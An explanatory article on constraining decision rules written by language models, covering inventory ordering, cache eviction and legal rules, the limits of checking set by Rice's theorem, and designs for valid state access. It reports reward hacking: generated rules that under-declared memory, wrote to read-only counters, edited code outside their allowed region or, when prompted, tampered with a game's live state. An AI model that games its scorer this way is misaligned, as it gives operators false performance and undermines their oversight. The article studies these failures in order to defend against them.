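# White-box constraints on decision rules written by language models

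## What is a machine-written decision rule, and what is a white-box constraint?

A decision rule is a program that takes the current state of a system and returns an action. The state is the data the rule may read when it decides. For a shop that sells soft drinks, the state might be the number of cans in the storeroom and the number already on a lorry, and the action is how many more to order. Research papers often call such a program a policy or a heuristic. People have long written these rules by hand, but large language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to written requests, can now write them too. A search procedure can request hundreds of versions from a model, try each in a simulator and keep the best.

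A white-box constraint is a requirement on the form of a decision rule's code, or on behaviour that can be proved from that code. "Never orders more than 40 cans, whatever the state" is a white-box constraint because someone can check it by examining the program. "Would have cost less than the present rule on last year's sales" is not, because it concerns a measured score and checking it takes a trial run. The phrase comes from *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes inventory rules. *InvEvolve* calls a rule white-box when it is structured, interpretable and easy to implement, and contrasts such rules with black-box deep learning methods.

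### Three ways to automate a decision

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Training by trial and error sets the network's numerical weights, and the trained network then takes the state as numbers and outputs an action. Anyone can read the weights, but they explain very little. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) say in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the networks' expressive power makes them hard to interpret and hard to check for a desired property.

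A language model can also decide directly, one case at a time. The operator describes the present situation in a prompt, the model picks an action, and the next situation needs another call. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses this arrangement as skill selection. Its leading example is SayCan, a robot system in which the model chooses among ready-made skills according to what the instruction means and what the robot can physically do. The model makes this choice internally each time.

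In the remaining arrangement, the model writes the rule as a program, which then runs without the model. Fu and colleagues call this programmatic policy generation and distinguish it from skill selection. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a steel mill, where a hot slab is rolled several times. Before each pass, someone has to choose how much to flatten the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The rules are deterministic Python functions that take ten numbers, including the slab's thickness, grain size and temperature, and return those three settings. Searches of 30 rounds took between 36 and 73 minutes, while simulating a full rolling job with a finished rule takes well under a second.

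White-box constraints make sense for this last arrangement because the whole decision procedure is a short text that a person or another program can read before it is first used.

### One turn of the synthesis loop

A model's first attempt is seldom its best, so these systems run a synthesis loop in which the model proposes a program, the system checks and scores it, and the result is fed back to the model. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version for simulated machines such as pendulums and walking robots in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*. The user supplies a task description, starter code and a scoring function. The system then prompts the model with the task description and two of the better programs found so far, and instructs it to improve on them. Each program the model proposes, called a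 candidate, may combine the two, alter one of them or be something new.

In this version, the system checks only that each candidate is complete and valid code, and discards those that are not. The rest go to the evaluator, the simulator or historical replay that produces the score. There, the program chooses an action, the simulated machine moves, and the program receives the new state and chooses again. The score is the sum of the rewards along the way. The system then stores the program and its score in a database, from which it draws examples for the next prompt, choosing higher-scoring programs more often.

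Siboni and colleagues make nearly every step more elaborate. Their model first sketches three strategies in words, selects one and only then writes code. If the code crashes, the model can try up to three times to repair it. The evaluator runs the result on eight rolling jobs and reports the total, along with which parts of the reward were weak and on which jobs, so that the next request can target a particular fault. Of 52 independent searches, half had found their best rule by the fourth turn, although the average was the eighth.

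Language models are better at choosing the form of a formula than the numbers in it. Bosio and colleagues therefore replace every number in a candidate with a placeholder and use a numerical optimiser to choose the values. This raised the reward from 159.1 to 252 on a simulated running robot and from 62.1 to 181.3 on a simulated four-legged robot. Huang and colleagues also tune the constants of their inventory rules separately. Separate tuning complicates any constraint on the finished program, because a property may hold for every setting of the constants or only for the tuned values, and whoever states the constraint has to say which they mean.

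### From restricted languages to free code

Before language models wrote decision rules, researchers already wanted rules that people could read and check. In 2018 Verma and colleagues proposed PIRL, a framework that searches for policies written in a small purpose-built programming language. The user narrows the language further with a "sketch", a grammar that lists which expressions a policy may contain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the sketch as a way to compensate for the size of the search space. Even with a sketch, direct search did poorly, so Verma's group first trained a neural network and then looked for the program that best imitated it. For a simulated racing car, one resulting rule for the accelerator used two of the 29 available sensors. It moved the engine-speed reading towards 0.44 when the car was almost exactly on the centre line, and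 towards 0.40 otherwise. The programs completed their laps but drove less well than the networks they imitated.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) also starts from a trained network but extracts a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Its algorithm, VIPER, gives extra weight to the states in which a wrong action would do the most harm. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks on the tasks tested. The tree structure also made proofs practical. For a toy version of the video game Pong, the researchers wrote "the paddle never misses the ball" as a set of linear inequalities and gave it to a solver, which found a starting position from which the tree lost. Making the paddle slightly longer removed this counterexample.

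Language models entered this line of work with FunSearch (2024) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. According to Huang and colleagues, FunSearch found improved algorithms for combinatorial problems, and AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size. In both systems the language model proposes ordinary code, so neither system needs a neural network to imitate or a hand-made language to search in. Siboni and colleagues place their work in the tradition of PIRL and VIPER, with a language model making the proposals.

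PIRL could only produce programs that fit the sketch, because its grammar could not express any others. A model that writes general Python can produce a loop that never ends or an order for minus six cans, so somebody now has to check what the grammar used to guarantee.

### A running example: how much to order

Huang and colleagues study a standard problem in inventory theory, the lost-sales system with a lead time. A shop places an order with its one supplier in each period, and the goods arrive L periods later. Customers also arrive in each period, and if the shelf is empty, they leave and the shop loses the sale. Each unit held in stock costs h, and each lost sale costs p. The aim is to minimize the long-run average cost.

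Two quantities carry most of the argument. The inventory position, IP, is the stock on hand plus all orders on the way. The gap is the distance from IP up to a target level S:

gap = max(0, S − IP)

A shop that always ordered the full gap would follow a base-stock rule. After a burst of demand such a rule places a large order, which may arrive when the burst is over and sit on the shelf. The capped base-stock rule, a well-established rule for this setting, limits each order to r units:

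order = min(gap, r)

Huang and colleagues ran two searches of ten rounds each, starting from five textbook rules and adding the best find of each round to the starting set for the next. One of the rules that came out was Tilted-PIC, short for a proportional inventory controller with an elastic cap:

order = max(0, min(round(K·gap), r_base + α·gap))

Here K is greater than 0 and at most 1.5, and α lies between 0 and 1. With K = 1, α = 0 and r_base = r, the machine-written rule becomes the hand-written capped base-stock rule for whole-number gaps. It differs from that rule in two ways. A K below 1 closes only part of the gap at a time, which damps the reaction to a brief burst of demand, and the cap grows with the gap, which speeds up recovery after the shop has nearly run out. Huang and colleagues offer this as a qualitative explanation, not a formal analysis, of why the machine-written rule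 often beats the capped base-stock rule in their simulations.

Some numbers make the difference concrete. Take S = 60, r = 15, K = 0.7, r_base = 10 and α = 0.2. (These values are for illustration and do not come from the InvEvolve experiments.)

| Inventory position | Gap | Capped base-stock order | K·gap, rounded | Elastic cap | Tilted-PIC order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
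| 50 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 35 | 25 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 15 | 28 | 18 | 18 |

At an inventory position of 50, the older rule orders 10 units and Tilted-PIC orders 7. At 20, the older rule orders 15, which is its cap, and Tilted-PIC orders 18. At 35, the two order the same amount. The formula also has a small flaw that does not show up in the table. It rounds the proportional part but not the cap, so at an inventory position of 38, where the gap is 22, the order comes to 14.4 units. A shop that sells whole cans would need one more rounding step.

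### The validity check g

Huang and colleagues restrict their search to candidates that pass a validity check. They write it as a function g that assigns each rule a 1 or a 0. A rule has g = 1 if it is "executable, interpretable, inventory-consistent, and satisfies the required white-box constraints". Those constraints may include, in their words, "valid state access, bounded arithmetic, a monotone threshold structure, or other auditability requirements". The main text defines none of the three examples and gives no procedure for computing g, so any precise meaning has to come from the wider literature on checking programs. The following working definitions fit that literature:

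- Valid state access: the rule reads only the data it is permitted to see and changes none of it.
- Bounded arithmetic: every result the rule computes stays within stated limits for every permitted input.
- Monotone threshold structure: the action moves in one direction as an input rises, and it switches on or off at a cut-off value. Tilted-PIC behaves this way in the example, since its order never shrinks as the gap widens and ordering stops once the inventory position reaches S.

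The conditions inside g are of different kinds, which Huang and colleagues do not discuss at length. Valid state access is largely about the code's form, so a checker can list the variables the code touches without running it. Bounded arithmetic is about the code's behaviour, because it must hold for every input, including those that no simulation happened to produce. The monotone threshold structure falls somewhere between the two. The word "structure" suggests a template for the code, but whether orders rise as stock falls is a fact about outputs, and a program can meet this condition even if it looks nothing like a textbook rule.

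"Executable" must mean more than syntactically valid, since the set of programs from which Huang and colleagues start already contains only syntactically admissible code. Presumably the rule must also run to the end and return a usable order. "Inventory-consistent" is vaguer. Huang and colleagues print a rule for a soft-drinks product that deliberately ignores orders on the way and looks only at the stock on hand, and they present it as a good example of an auditable heuristic. If that rule has g = 1, "inventory-consistent" can't mean that a rule must count the orders on the way before it places another, though that is a natural reading. It must mean something weaker, perhaps only that orders are never negative and that the stock accounts add up.

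The remaining term, "interpretable", has no agreed test. Verma and colleagues use the language and the sketch together to define what they consider interpretable. A second view requires only that someone can trace how a decision was made. Every decision tree passes this test, because each action follows from a path of answered questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rejects that test as too weak. It requires simulatability, which means that a person can carry out the rule's computation unaided, and VIPER's deeper trees fail. Tilted-PIC passes even this test, which a reader can confirm by working through a row of the table. A rule with forty branches and a dozen tuned constants might be traceable but too complex for a person to follow, and g must still be either 1 or 0 for that rule.

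A further difficulty is that Huang and colleagues, in their theory, apply g only after a step that merges programs with equivalent logic into a single policy. Suppose one program computes the Tilted-PIC order in three clear lines and another does so in two hundred obscure ones. If the merging step works as intended, both count as the same policy and receive the same value of g, although an auditor would accept the first and send back the second.

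## Why restrict the program when its results can be tested?

Every restriction on a program's form excludes some candidates that might have scored well, so it needs a reason. The obvious objection is that the score already measures what the operator cares about. If a simulator accurately reproduces a shop's customers and deliveries, and a candidate keeps costs low there for thousands of simulated weeks, it is unclear why it should matter which variables the code uses or whether a person can understand it.

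Learning theory gives this objection some support. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that puts almost no restrictions on a program's form, requiring only that it compile and finish in time. A language model proposes programs, and the system runs each one on held-out labelled examples and selects the one with the fewest errors. The method often recovered the exact rule behind the data from 200 labelled examples, on tasks such as identifying prime numbers.

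A classical result explains why short programs need so few examples. Suppose that some program of L symbols, drawn from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, computes the true rule. A search tries programs in order of length and returns the first that agrees with all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of that program is at most

(L·log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)) / m

For a program of 100 characters, an alphabet of 128 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 498. The error rate is therefore below 5% with 10,000 examples and below 0.5% with 100,000. The formula does not depend on how readable the program is.

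However, this result holds only if the inputs come from the same source as the examples and the examples have correct answers. Even then, the error rate is an average, so a program may still fail badly on rare inputs. Cache and inventory rules have no known correct answers to test against. A simulator scores them instead, and a rule's own code may influence what the simulator measures.

### Cache rules that misreported their size

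A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again. When it fills up, an eviction rule determines what to remove. The hit rate is the share of requests that the cache can answer. In *VULCAN*, a paper for the EuroSys conference of April 2027, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction rules with no restrictions on the code. They ran the rules in an existing simulator, libCacheSim, on ten recorded sequences of requests, and compared them with first-in, first-out, which evicts whatever has been in the cache longest.

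Their first experiment was a synthesis loop of fifty iterations. Many eviction rules use memory to store data about each cached item, such as its request count. The simulator, libCacheSim, uses the number of bytes each rule declares for this data to decide whether another item fits. Several candidates, including the best one, declared 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more items than the cache had room for, and the hit rate went up.

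This effect is larger when the items are smaller. If a cache of one million bytes holds 100-byte items (numbers chosen for illustration) with 40 bytes of notes per item, 7,142 items fit. If the declared size of the notes is 16 bytes, the simulator admits 8,620 items, or 21% more. With 4,096-byte items, the same false declaration leads the simulator to admit only 0.6% more.

It is hard to say how much the false figures inflated the gains in the experiment. According to the main text, several candidates were faulty, but according to an appendix, all fifty under-reported. In the main text, the best rule has a gain of 1.2% to 13.66% over first-in, first-out after the team fixed the fault by hand. The appendix lists gains of 3% to 5.1% with the fault in place. These ranges can't be measurements of the same thing, so the inflation can't be calculated by subtracting one from the other.

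All of this can happen by accident. A wrong constant is an ordinary mistake, and a search that keeps high-scoring programs will also keep a mistake that raises the score.

### Repairing the scorer

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the intended task. A defender of testing can rightly blame libCacheSim here, because it should have measured the memory instead of relying on the rule, which would have closed the loophole. But somebody has to find each loophole first, and there seem to be a lot of them.

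*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a close parallel. Here the cache holds a language model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, and each candidate program returns a list of entries to keep. The evaluator never checked that the list matched the cache's budget, so a program could improve its score by keeping too many entries. The researchers added the check, corrected two evolved programs and ran them again. They also found a candidate that used the same kind of trick in code that the search was not supposed to change. Their search tool, OpenEvolve, has markers for the part of a program that the model may change, but it did not enforce them when the model submitted its changes as edits. Its default prompt did not mention the markers either.

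Rerunning a test doesn't always reveal that a program has exploited the scorer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five scorers and found that three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a transaction-scheduling problem, the 69 highest-scoring programs all contained the same exploit. On another task, the program had to plan how to send data across a network, and the simulator priced the plan using connection data that the program had submitted. The simulator priced a plan with false data at the same fraction of its true cost on every rerun, and only a comparison with the real network exposed the error.

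Reviewing the scorer beforehand does not catch every loophole either. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A reviewing model checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. It caught common ones, but new ones still turned up regularly during the search.

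One system, Vesper, has a second model read every candidate that passes evaluation and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Candidates that fail this review cannot serve as parents for later ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), which presents Vesper, explains that otherwise a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole search. This supports much of the case for restriction, since the code is inspected because the score alone is not trustworthy. However, the second model's opinion does not guarantee that the code solves the problem without exploiting the scorer.

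### A fault in code that no test ran

In their second experiment, Dwivedula and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 more freedom and better tools. It worked through Claude Code, a coding agent that can search and edit files and run commands, and it could call the evaluator repeatedly before submitting a rule. Producing each of the ten rules took 11 to 28 minutes and an average of 57 tool calls, and cost about $3.20. None of the rules used the metadata loophole.

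Four of the ten rules changed internal counters that libCacheSim offers for reading only. According to the appendix, the best-scoring rule broke this kind of condition by writing the current time over a field that the simulator maintains for each item. A check for valid state access would catch this change, but it would affect the hit rate only if another part of the simulator used the field during the test. In a different configuration, another component might rely on the field and receive wrong data.

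The second-best rule had a double-free bug, meaning it released the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. In libCacheSim, one function evicts an item the rule selects when the cache is full, and another deletes a particular item on request. The bug was in the deletion function, but the evaluator only called the eviction function, so the rule passed.

A better test would have caught this bug too, but someone would have had to think of it. More generally, a test only samples inputs. If n independent runs produce no failure, the largest failure rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a cache that makes a million evictions a day. Even this estimate only covers the kind of input that the runs sampled, and no run tested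 the deletion function.

A proof can cover states that a simulation never reaches, as the shop from the running example shows. If its storeroom holds up to 100 cans and four orders of up to 22 cans each may be on the way, the shop can be in about 28 million states. A simulation of 10,000 periods visits at most one in 2,800 of them. Many of the others would never occur in ordinary trading, but a typing error in the stock records could produce one. With S = 60, r_base = 10 and α = 0.2, Tilted-PIC never orders more than 10 + 0.2·gap. The gap never exceeds 60 because the inventory position is never negative, so the rule never orders more than 22 cans in any of the 28 million states.

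But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The limit of 22 cans doesn't show that 22 is a sensible order. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out the double-free bug, but it would not have caught the false 16 bytes unless someone had also required that declared memory equal actual memory. To fix these problems, Dwivedula and colleagues use a restricted language that guarantees memory safety, freedom from leaks and termination, and they leave the bookkeeping that the model got wrong to trusted code written by developers. They still choose among the permitted rules by running them, because a proof of safety doesn't show which rule gets the most hits.

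Their two experiments are small, covering one model, one simulator and sixty rules, and the paper uses the failures to motivate its own system. They give no reliable estimate of how often such faults occur, but they do show that a rule can rank first or second in a search and still be unfit to install.

### Writing the rule once or asking the model every time

A fixed program is easier to oversee than a model that decides each case, though an operator who distrusts generated code might prefer the model. If the program reads only the state, it returns the same action whenever the state is the same. An auditor with yesterday's records can run it again, follow it line by line and see why it ordered 14 cans. This fails if the program also reads a clock or draws random numbers, so limiting what a rule may read helps with audits as well as with safety. The program also takes very little compute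 to run a million times, whereas putting a million cases to a model takes a million calls.

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, built such a system for investors who screen company founders. Their data set, VCBench, holds 4,500 anonymised founder profiles. About 9% of the founders succeeded, meaning their company was listed, was sold or raised more than $500 million. In each of two rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received 120 profiles, half of them successes, and wrote 30 short Python rules. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and had already taken a company to a listing or sale. Having a model apply 30 such rules to every founder would take 135,000 answers, whereas here one call produced code that gave them all.

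The system was meant to keep a rule only if it matched between 1% and 50% of founders and those founders succeeded more often than average by a statistically significant margin. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then assigned a weight to each remaining rule.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Generated rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
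| GPT-4o, asked directly | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| o3, asked directly | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |

Precision is the share of selected founders who succeeded, recall is the share of successful founders whom the method selected, and F0.5 combines the two with more weight on precision. Mahesh and colleagues say that their method outperforms GPT-4o, which is true for precision, but the final version is slightly behind on F0.5, the measure for which they tuned it. The reported F0.5 of 25.0% is also odd, because a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% would give 29.8%. Averaging over separate parts of the data may explain some of the difference.

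There are other reasons for caution. Four of the five second-round rules that the paper lists as strongest match fewer than 1% of founders, which is below the paper's own minimum. The filter used the outcomes of all 4,500 founders before cross-validation began, which can make the result look better than it is. Eight of the eleven authors work at Vela Research, and several of them also helped build VCBench. The study does support the modest conclusion that rules written once can perform nearly as well as some models asked case by case. It did not measure how often a model changes its answer about the same founder, so its argument for determinism is untested.

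### Nested exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did measure models on individual cases. They studied legal rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C cancels B". One of their test laws, an invented statute on spacecraft crews, requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. Written as logic, an applicant passes if

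(B and not C) or D or A

where A is the basic requirement, B is being 60 or over, C is an orbital mission and D is 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because D holds. A 61-year-old with 200 hours and no licence passes for a suborbital flight and fails for an orbital one.

The benchmark has 225 such cases in four areas, two from British immigration rules and two invented. Simpson and colleagues tested eight models, though not every model in every area. They recommend the other arrangement, in which a language model drafts the rules from the legal text and an engine applies them to each applicant. The engine is built on an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied.

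In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. It rejected the 59-year-old every time. The researchers repeated each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong, so a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped. When they told the model to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

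In April they repeated the original test with the same prompt and the same model name. Opus 4.6 improved to 67 of 68 correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat its test. For oversight, this instability is the most useful finding in the paper. An operator who approves a model based on a March test may be running something different in April without having changed anything, while a compiled rule stays the same until someone edits it.

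The paper's headline comparison deserves less weight. The engine scored 100% on the 225 cases, but the answer key was the set of rules the engine was running, so the score measures consistency with those rules, not legal accuracy. Some of the strongest models also reached 100% in individual areas. All three authors have a commercial interest because they are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the engine and is piloting it in British immigration work, where solicitors make the final decision. They declare this interest and have published the cases, prompts and results.

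A fairer trial used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks with its own answers. The engine's system got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6. On the six tasks the researchers chose at random, its lead over these two models was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 did far worse, but largely because of the prompt format. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its accuracy from 54% to 93%. LegalBench cases are written in ordinary prose, so a language model first had to turn each one into the fields that the engine reads. Compiled rules avoid a model call for each case only when the state is already structured data, as in a stockroom or a cache.

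### Readable rules with the wrong aim

Simpson and colleagues state that their engine guarantees that its rules are executed correctly, but not that the rules themselves are correct. If the model misreads a statute while drafting the rules, the engine will apply the misreading to every applicant it affects. Their main safeguard is a set of test cases written by subject experts, so they still rely on testing where no proof is available.

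Being able to read a rule does not settle what it should be for. Mahesh and colleagues list a founder rule that gives credit for attending one of the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Anyone can read it, and the founders it matches succeeded at 2.18 times the average rate. An investor still has to decide whether to screen people that way, and whether a founder who built a modest, profitable company should count as a failure.

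The same can happen in the shop. Suppose the owner sets p, the cost of a lost sale, to the profit on one can, although customers who find the shelf empty often never come back. A search would then find a rule that keeps too little stock. The rule might read only the permitted data, never order more than 22 cans, and always order more as stock falls. A simulator using the same p would rank it first.

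## How is a rule confined to permitted data and operations?

Nobody can build a checker that reads any program a language model might write and always tells a shop owner correctly whether the program could ever order more cans than the storeroom holds. This limit follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. In a language that can express every computation, no procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

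No checker can correctly predict what every program will do. Suppose an ordering rule searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and orders a million cans if it finds one. Whether it ever places that order depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted since 1742. A checker that was right about every program would settle the conjecture and all questions like it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will stop.

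Two papers from November 2026 apply this old result to the output of language models, and both acknowledge that they build on classical ideas. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that has to approve or refuse a program based on its code. Anyone can confirm a breach of "never order more than 40 cans" by running the program until it happens, but no amount of watching confirms that it never will. Two other requirements are harder still, because no general procedure confirms either breaches or compliance: that the output must not depend on a secret, and that the program must eventually answer every request.

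Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume that a model can produce any text and that no procedure can decide which texts the policy forbids. They show that a guard that blocks every forbidden text must then also block infinitely many harmless ones. They also restate Rice's theorem so that it applies to the actions a program takes rather than the result it returns. This version suits decision rules better because a program can overwrite a stock record without ever returning an order.

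Neither paper shows that checkers fail often. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden operation, nearly always within the first few dozen steps. Running each program for 128 steps caught every violation. Only programs written to defeat the checker make it fail reliably. A search for high-scoring rules probably falls between random programs and programs written to defeat the checker, because nobody is trying to fool the checker but the search keeps any trick that raises the score.

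### Programs that a checker can judge

Rice's theorem applies only when programs may run forever. If every loop in a rule has a fixed maximum number of iterations, and the rule has a finite set of possible inputs, a checker can run it on every input and check the results. Amer and colleagues also exempt programs whose maximum number of steps can be computed from their text. They add that the theorem still applies if programs in a restricted format can compute everything they could before. A house style that requires short functions and clear names, for example, makes code easier to read but doesn't limit what it can compute.

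Even then, the check may be too slow to be practical. The shop from the running example can be in about 28 million states, so a computer that evaluates 100,000 states a second can check them all in less than five minutes. But the rules for the steel mill take ten numbers, and if each is an ordinary 64-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴⁰ possible inputs, a 193-digit number.

A cleverer checker can avoid trying every case for many programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for all of them. Given any checker and a time limit, someone can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so a verdict that arrives well before the limit is wrong. A checker that always finishes well before the limit must therefore sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. In a simulation with eight checkers, each facing a program written against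 it, only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right.

When a checker cannot tell whether a program is permitted, rejecting it is a good option. Pérez-Acle points out that a checker does not have to classify every program. It needs a recognisable set that contains everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. A synthesis loop does not have to admit any particular candidate, so wrongly rejecting one usually requires little more than another call to the model. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already works this way. People can add small programs called eBPF programs to it, but a verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

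The set can be too small, though, and leave out safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude criterion on toy machines with a few states, admitting a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The criterion never admitted an unsafe machine. But such a crude test rejects a larger share of safe programs as the programs get larger. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

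### What valid state access requires

Valid state access (reading only permitted data and changing none of it) has four practical requirements: a fixed function signature, a read-only view of the state, no hidden memory between calls, and no access to future data.

A function signature lists what a function receives and what it returns. For the shop, the signature could be `order(on_hand, pipeline)`, where the function receives the stock on hand and the list of orders on the way, and returns a whole number. The model writes a function to match the signature, and the evaluator uses the signature to call it. The signature protects the rest of the system only if the objects passed to the function are harmless.

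*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) shows how a strict function signature can fail to confine a rule. Language models wrote Python policies for simulated characters in two games. In one of them, Cleanup, ten characters collect apples, which grow back only if some of the characters spend time cleaning a polluted river. Each policy received the environment and the character's number, and had to return a whole number from 0 to 8. But the environment was the live game itself, so a policy could change the game as well as observe it.

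Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find policies that exploited this, and it produced five attacks. One moved the character directly onto apples, and another disabled rivals by setting their time-out to infinity. The single change that increased the character's reward most made new apples appear at every step. It raised the reward from 17 to 999 when the other nine characters followed a simple nearest-apple rule. It also gave the whole group a higher collection rate than any ordinary policy did, so a user watching the group's results would have seen an improvement.

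A syntax check screened every policy for dangerous operations such as opening files or using the network, and a 50-step trial tested for crashes. All five attacks passed both. They changed the positions, apples, waste and time-outs, which the prompt had listed as data the policy could read. A perfect list of permitted names would also have let them through, because it would not have stopped a policy from writing to data it was only meant to read.

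These attacks came from a prompt that requested them. Gallego found no evidence that the models had tampered with the game in the ordinary runs, but leaves open whether they would do so without adversarial prompting. There were only three ordinary runs per configuration, each with three rounds of refinement. In the cache experiments described earlier, however, four of ten rules changed read-only counters although nobody had requested an attack.

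Gallego lists three remedies. A read-only proxy is an object that allows reads of the state and refuses writes. Hashing computes a short fingerprint of the state before and after each call to reveal any change. Process isolation runs the rule as a separate program that cannot reach the original state. Amer and colleagues give theoretical support for this sort of control at run time. They prove that a monitor that observes every action and can stop it enforces a ban on listed actions exactly, even where no check of the program's text could. However, the monitor stops the rule mid-decision, so the operator then needs another way to get an action.

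An easier way to protect a small state is to pass it to the rule as numbers and tuples (fixed lists) of numbers, which a Python function cannot alter. If the evaluator passes the shop's stock as an integer and its outstanding orders as a tuple of integers, the rule cannot change either.

Hidden memory is data that a rule stores privately between calls. It undermines audits for the same reason that clocks and random numbers do. It also undermines testing, because a rule that counts its own calls could behave well for the 10,000 periods of a simulation and differently in period 10,001.

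In Python, hidden memory is easy to create by accident. If the first line of a function is `def order(on_hand, pipeline, seen=[])`, Python creates the list `seen` once and reuses it in every later call. A rule that appends each day's stock to this list keeps a record that does not appear in the state. Global variables, files and the computer's clock can also let a rule use data outside the state. If a rule needs history, such as average sales over eight weeks, that history should be part of the state, where an auditor can see it.

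### Keeping tomorrow's demand out of reach

An evaluator often scores an ordering rule by replaying past demand. It starts in the first week of last year, gets an order from the rule, subtracts that week's demand and moves to the next week. The evaluator has the whole year's figures in memory, although the shop had none of them in that first week.

Suppose that orders take two weeks to arrive, that deliveries come in before customers do, and that demand in the first six weeks was 12, 9, 30, 11, 14 and 8 cans. (These numbers are for illustration.) Python counts the entries of a list from 0. If the rule receives the full list and `week`, the number of weeks already past, one line is enough to beat every honest rule:

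`return demand[week + 2]`

In week 1, when `week` is 0, the rule orders 30 cans, which arrive in week 3, when customers want 30. In week 2 it orders 11, which arrive in week 4. Once the opening stock has gone, the shop has no leftover cans and loses no sales, so its cost is zero until the record runs out. In the real shop, the record has no entry for two weeks from now, so the rule crashes or, if somebody has filled the empty weeks with zeros, orders nothing.

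A reviewer would notice that line, but other leaks are harder to see. An evaluator might include a field called `peak_demand`, calculated over the full year, which would reveal the size of the August rush to a rule running in March. If the evaluator generates demand at random, a rule that can read the state of the random number generator can calculate all future demand. Even past demand can be off limits. When a shop runs out of stock, it records only what it sold, so it never knows the true demand for those weeks unless someone counts the customers who leave.

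The safest design is for the evaluator to build a new state each week from data that the shop would have had by then, and to pass nothing else to the rule. Dwivedula and colleagues do this when they replay recorded availability of spot machines, which are cloud computers that are cheap but can be withdrawn at any time. At each step, the simulator gives their scheduling rule the job's fixed details, its progress so far and whether a spot machine is available now, but not the rest of the recording.

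An evaluator can test for remaining leaks by running the rule on two demand histories that are identical up to week 20 and different afterwards. If the orders differ in any week up to week 20, the rule has either used information from the future or drawn a random number. If the orders match through week 20, the test has found no leak, but one could still appear with other histories.

Access checks cannot detect foresight that is written into the rule itself. If the week number is a permitted input and the search scores every candidate on the same year, a candidate can contain a line that orders 80 cans in week 31 because week 33 was hot that year. The rule reads only permitted data, but it has memorised the year it was scored on. The operator therefore has to score the final rule on a year that the search never used.

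### Walking the syntax tree

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, a tree of statements and expressions, without running any of it. A checker can then visit each part of the tree and compare it with a list. Here is Tilted-PIC in five lines, with the illustrative constants from the running example and the missing rounding step added:

```python
def order(on_hand, pipeline):
    position = on_hand + sum(pipeline)
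    gap = max(0, 60 - position)
    cap = int(10 + 0.2 * gap)
    return min(round(0.7 * gap), cap)
```

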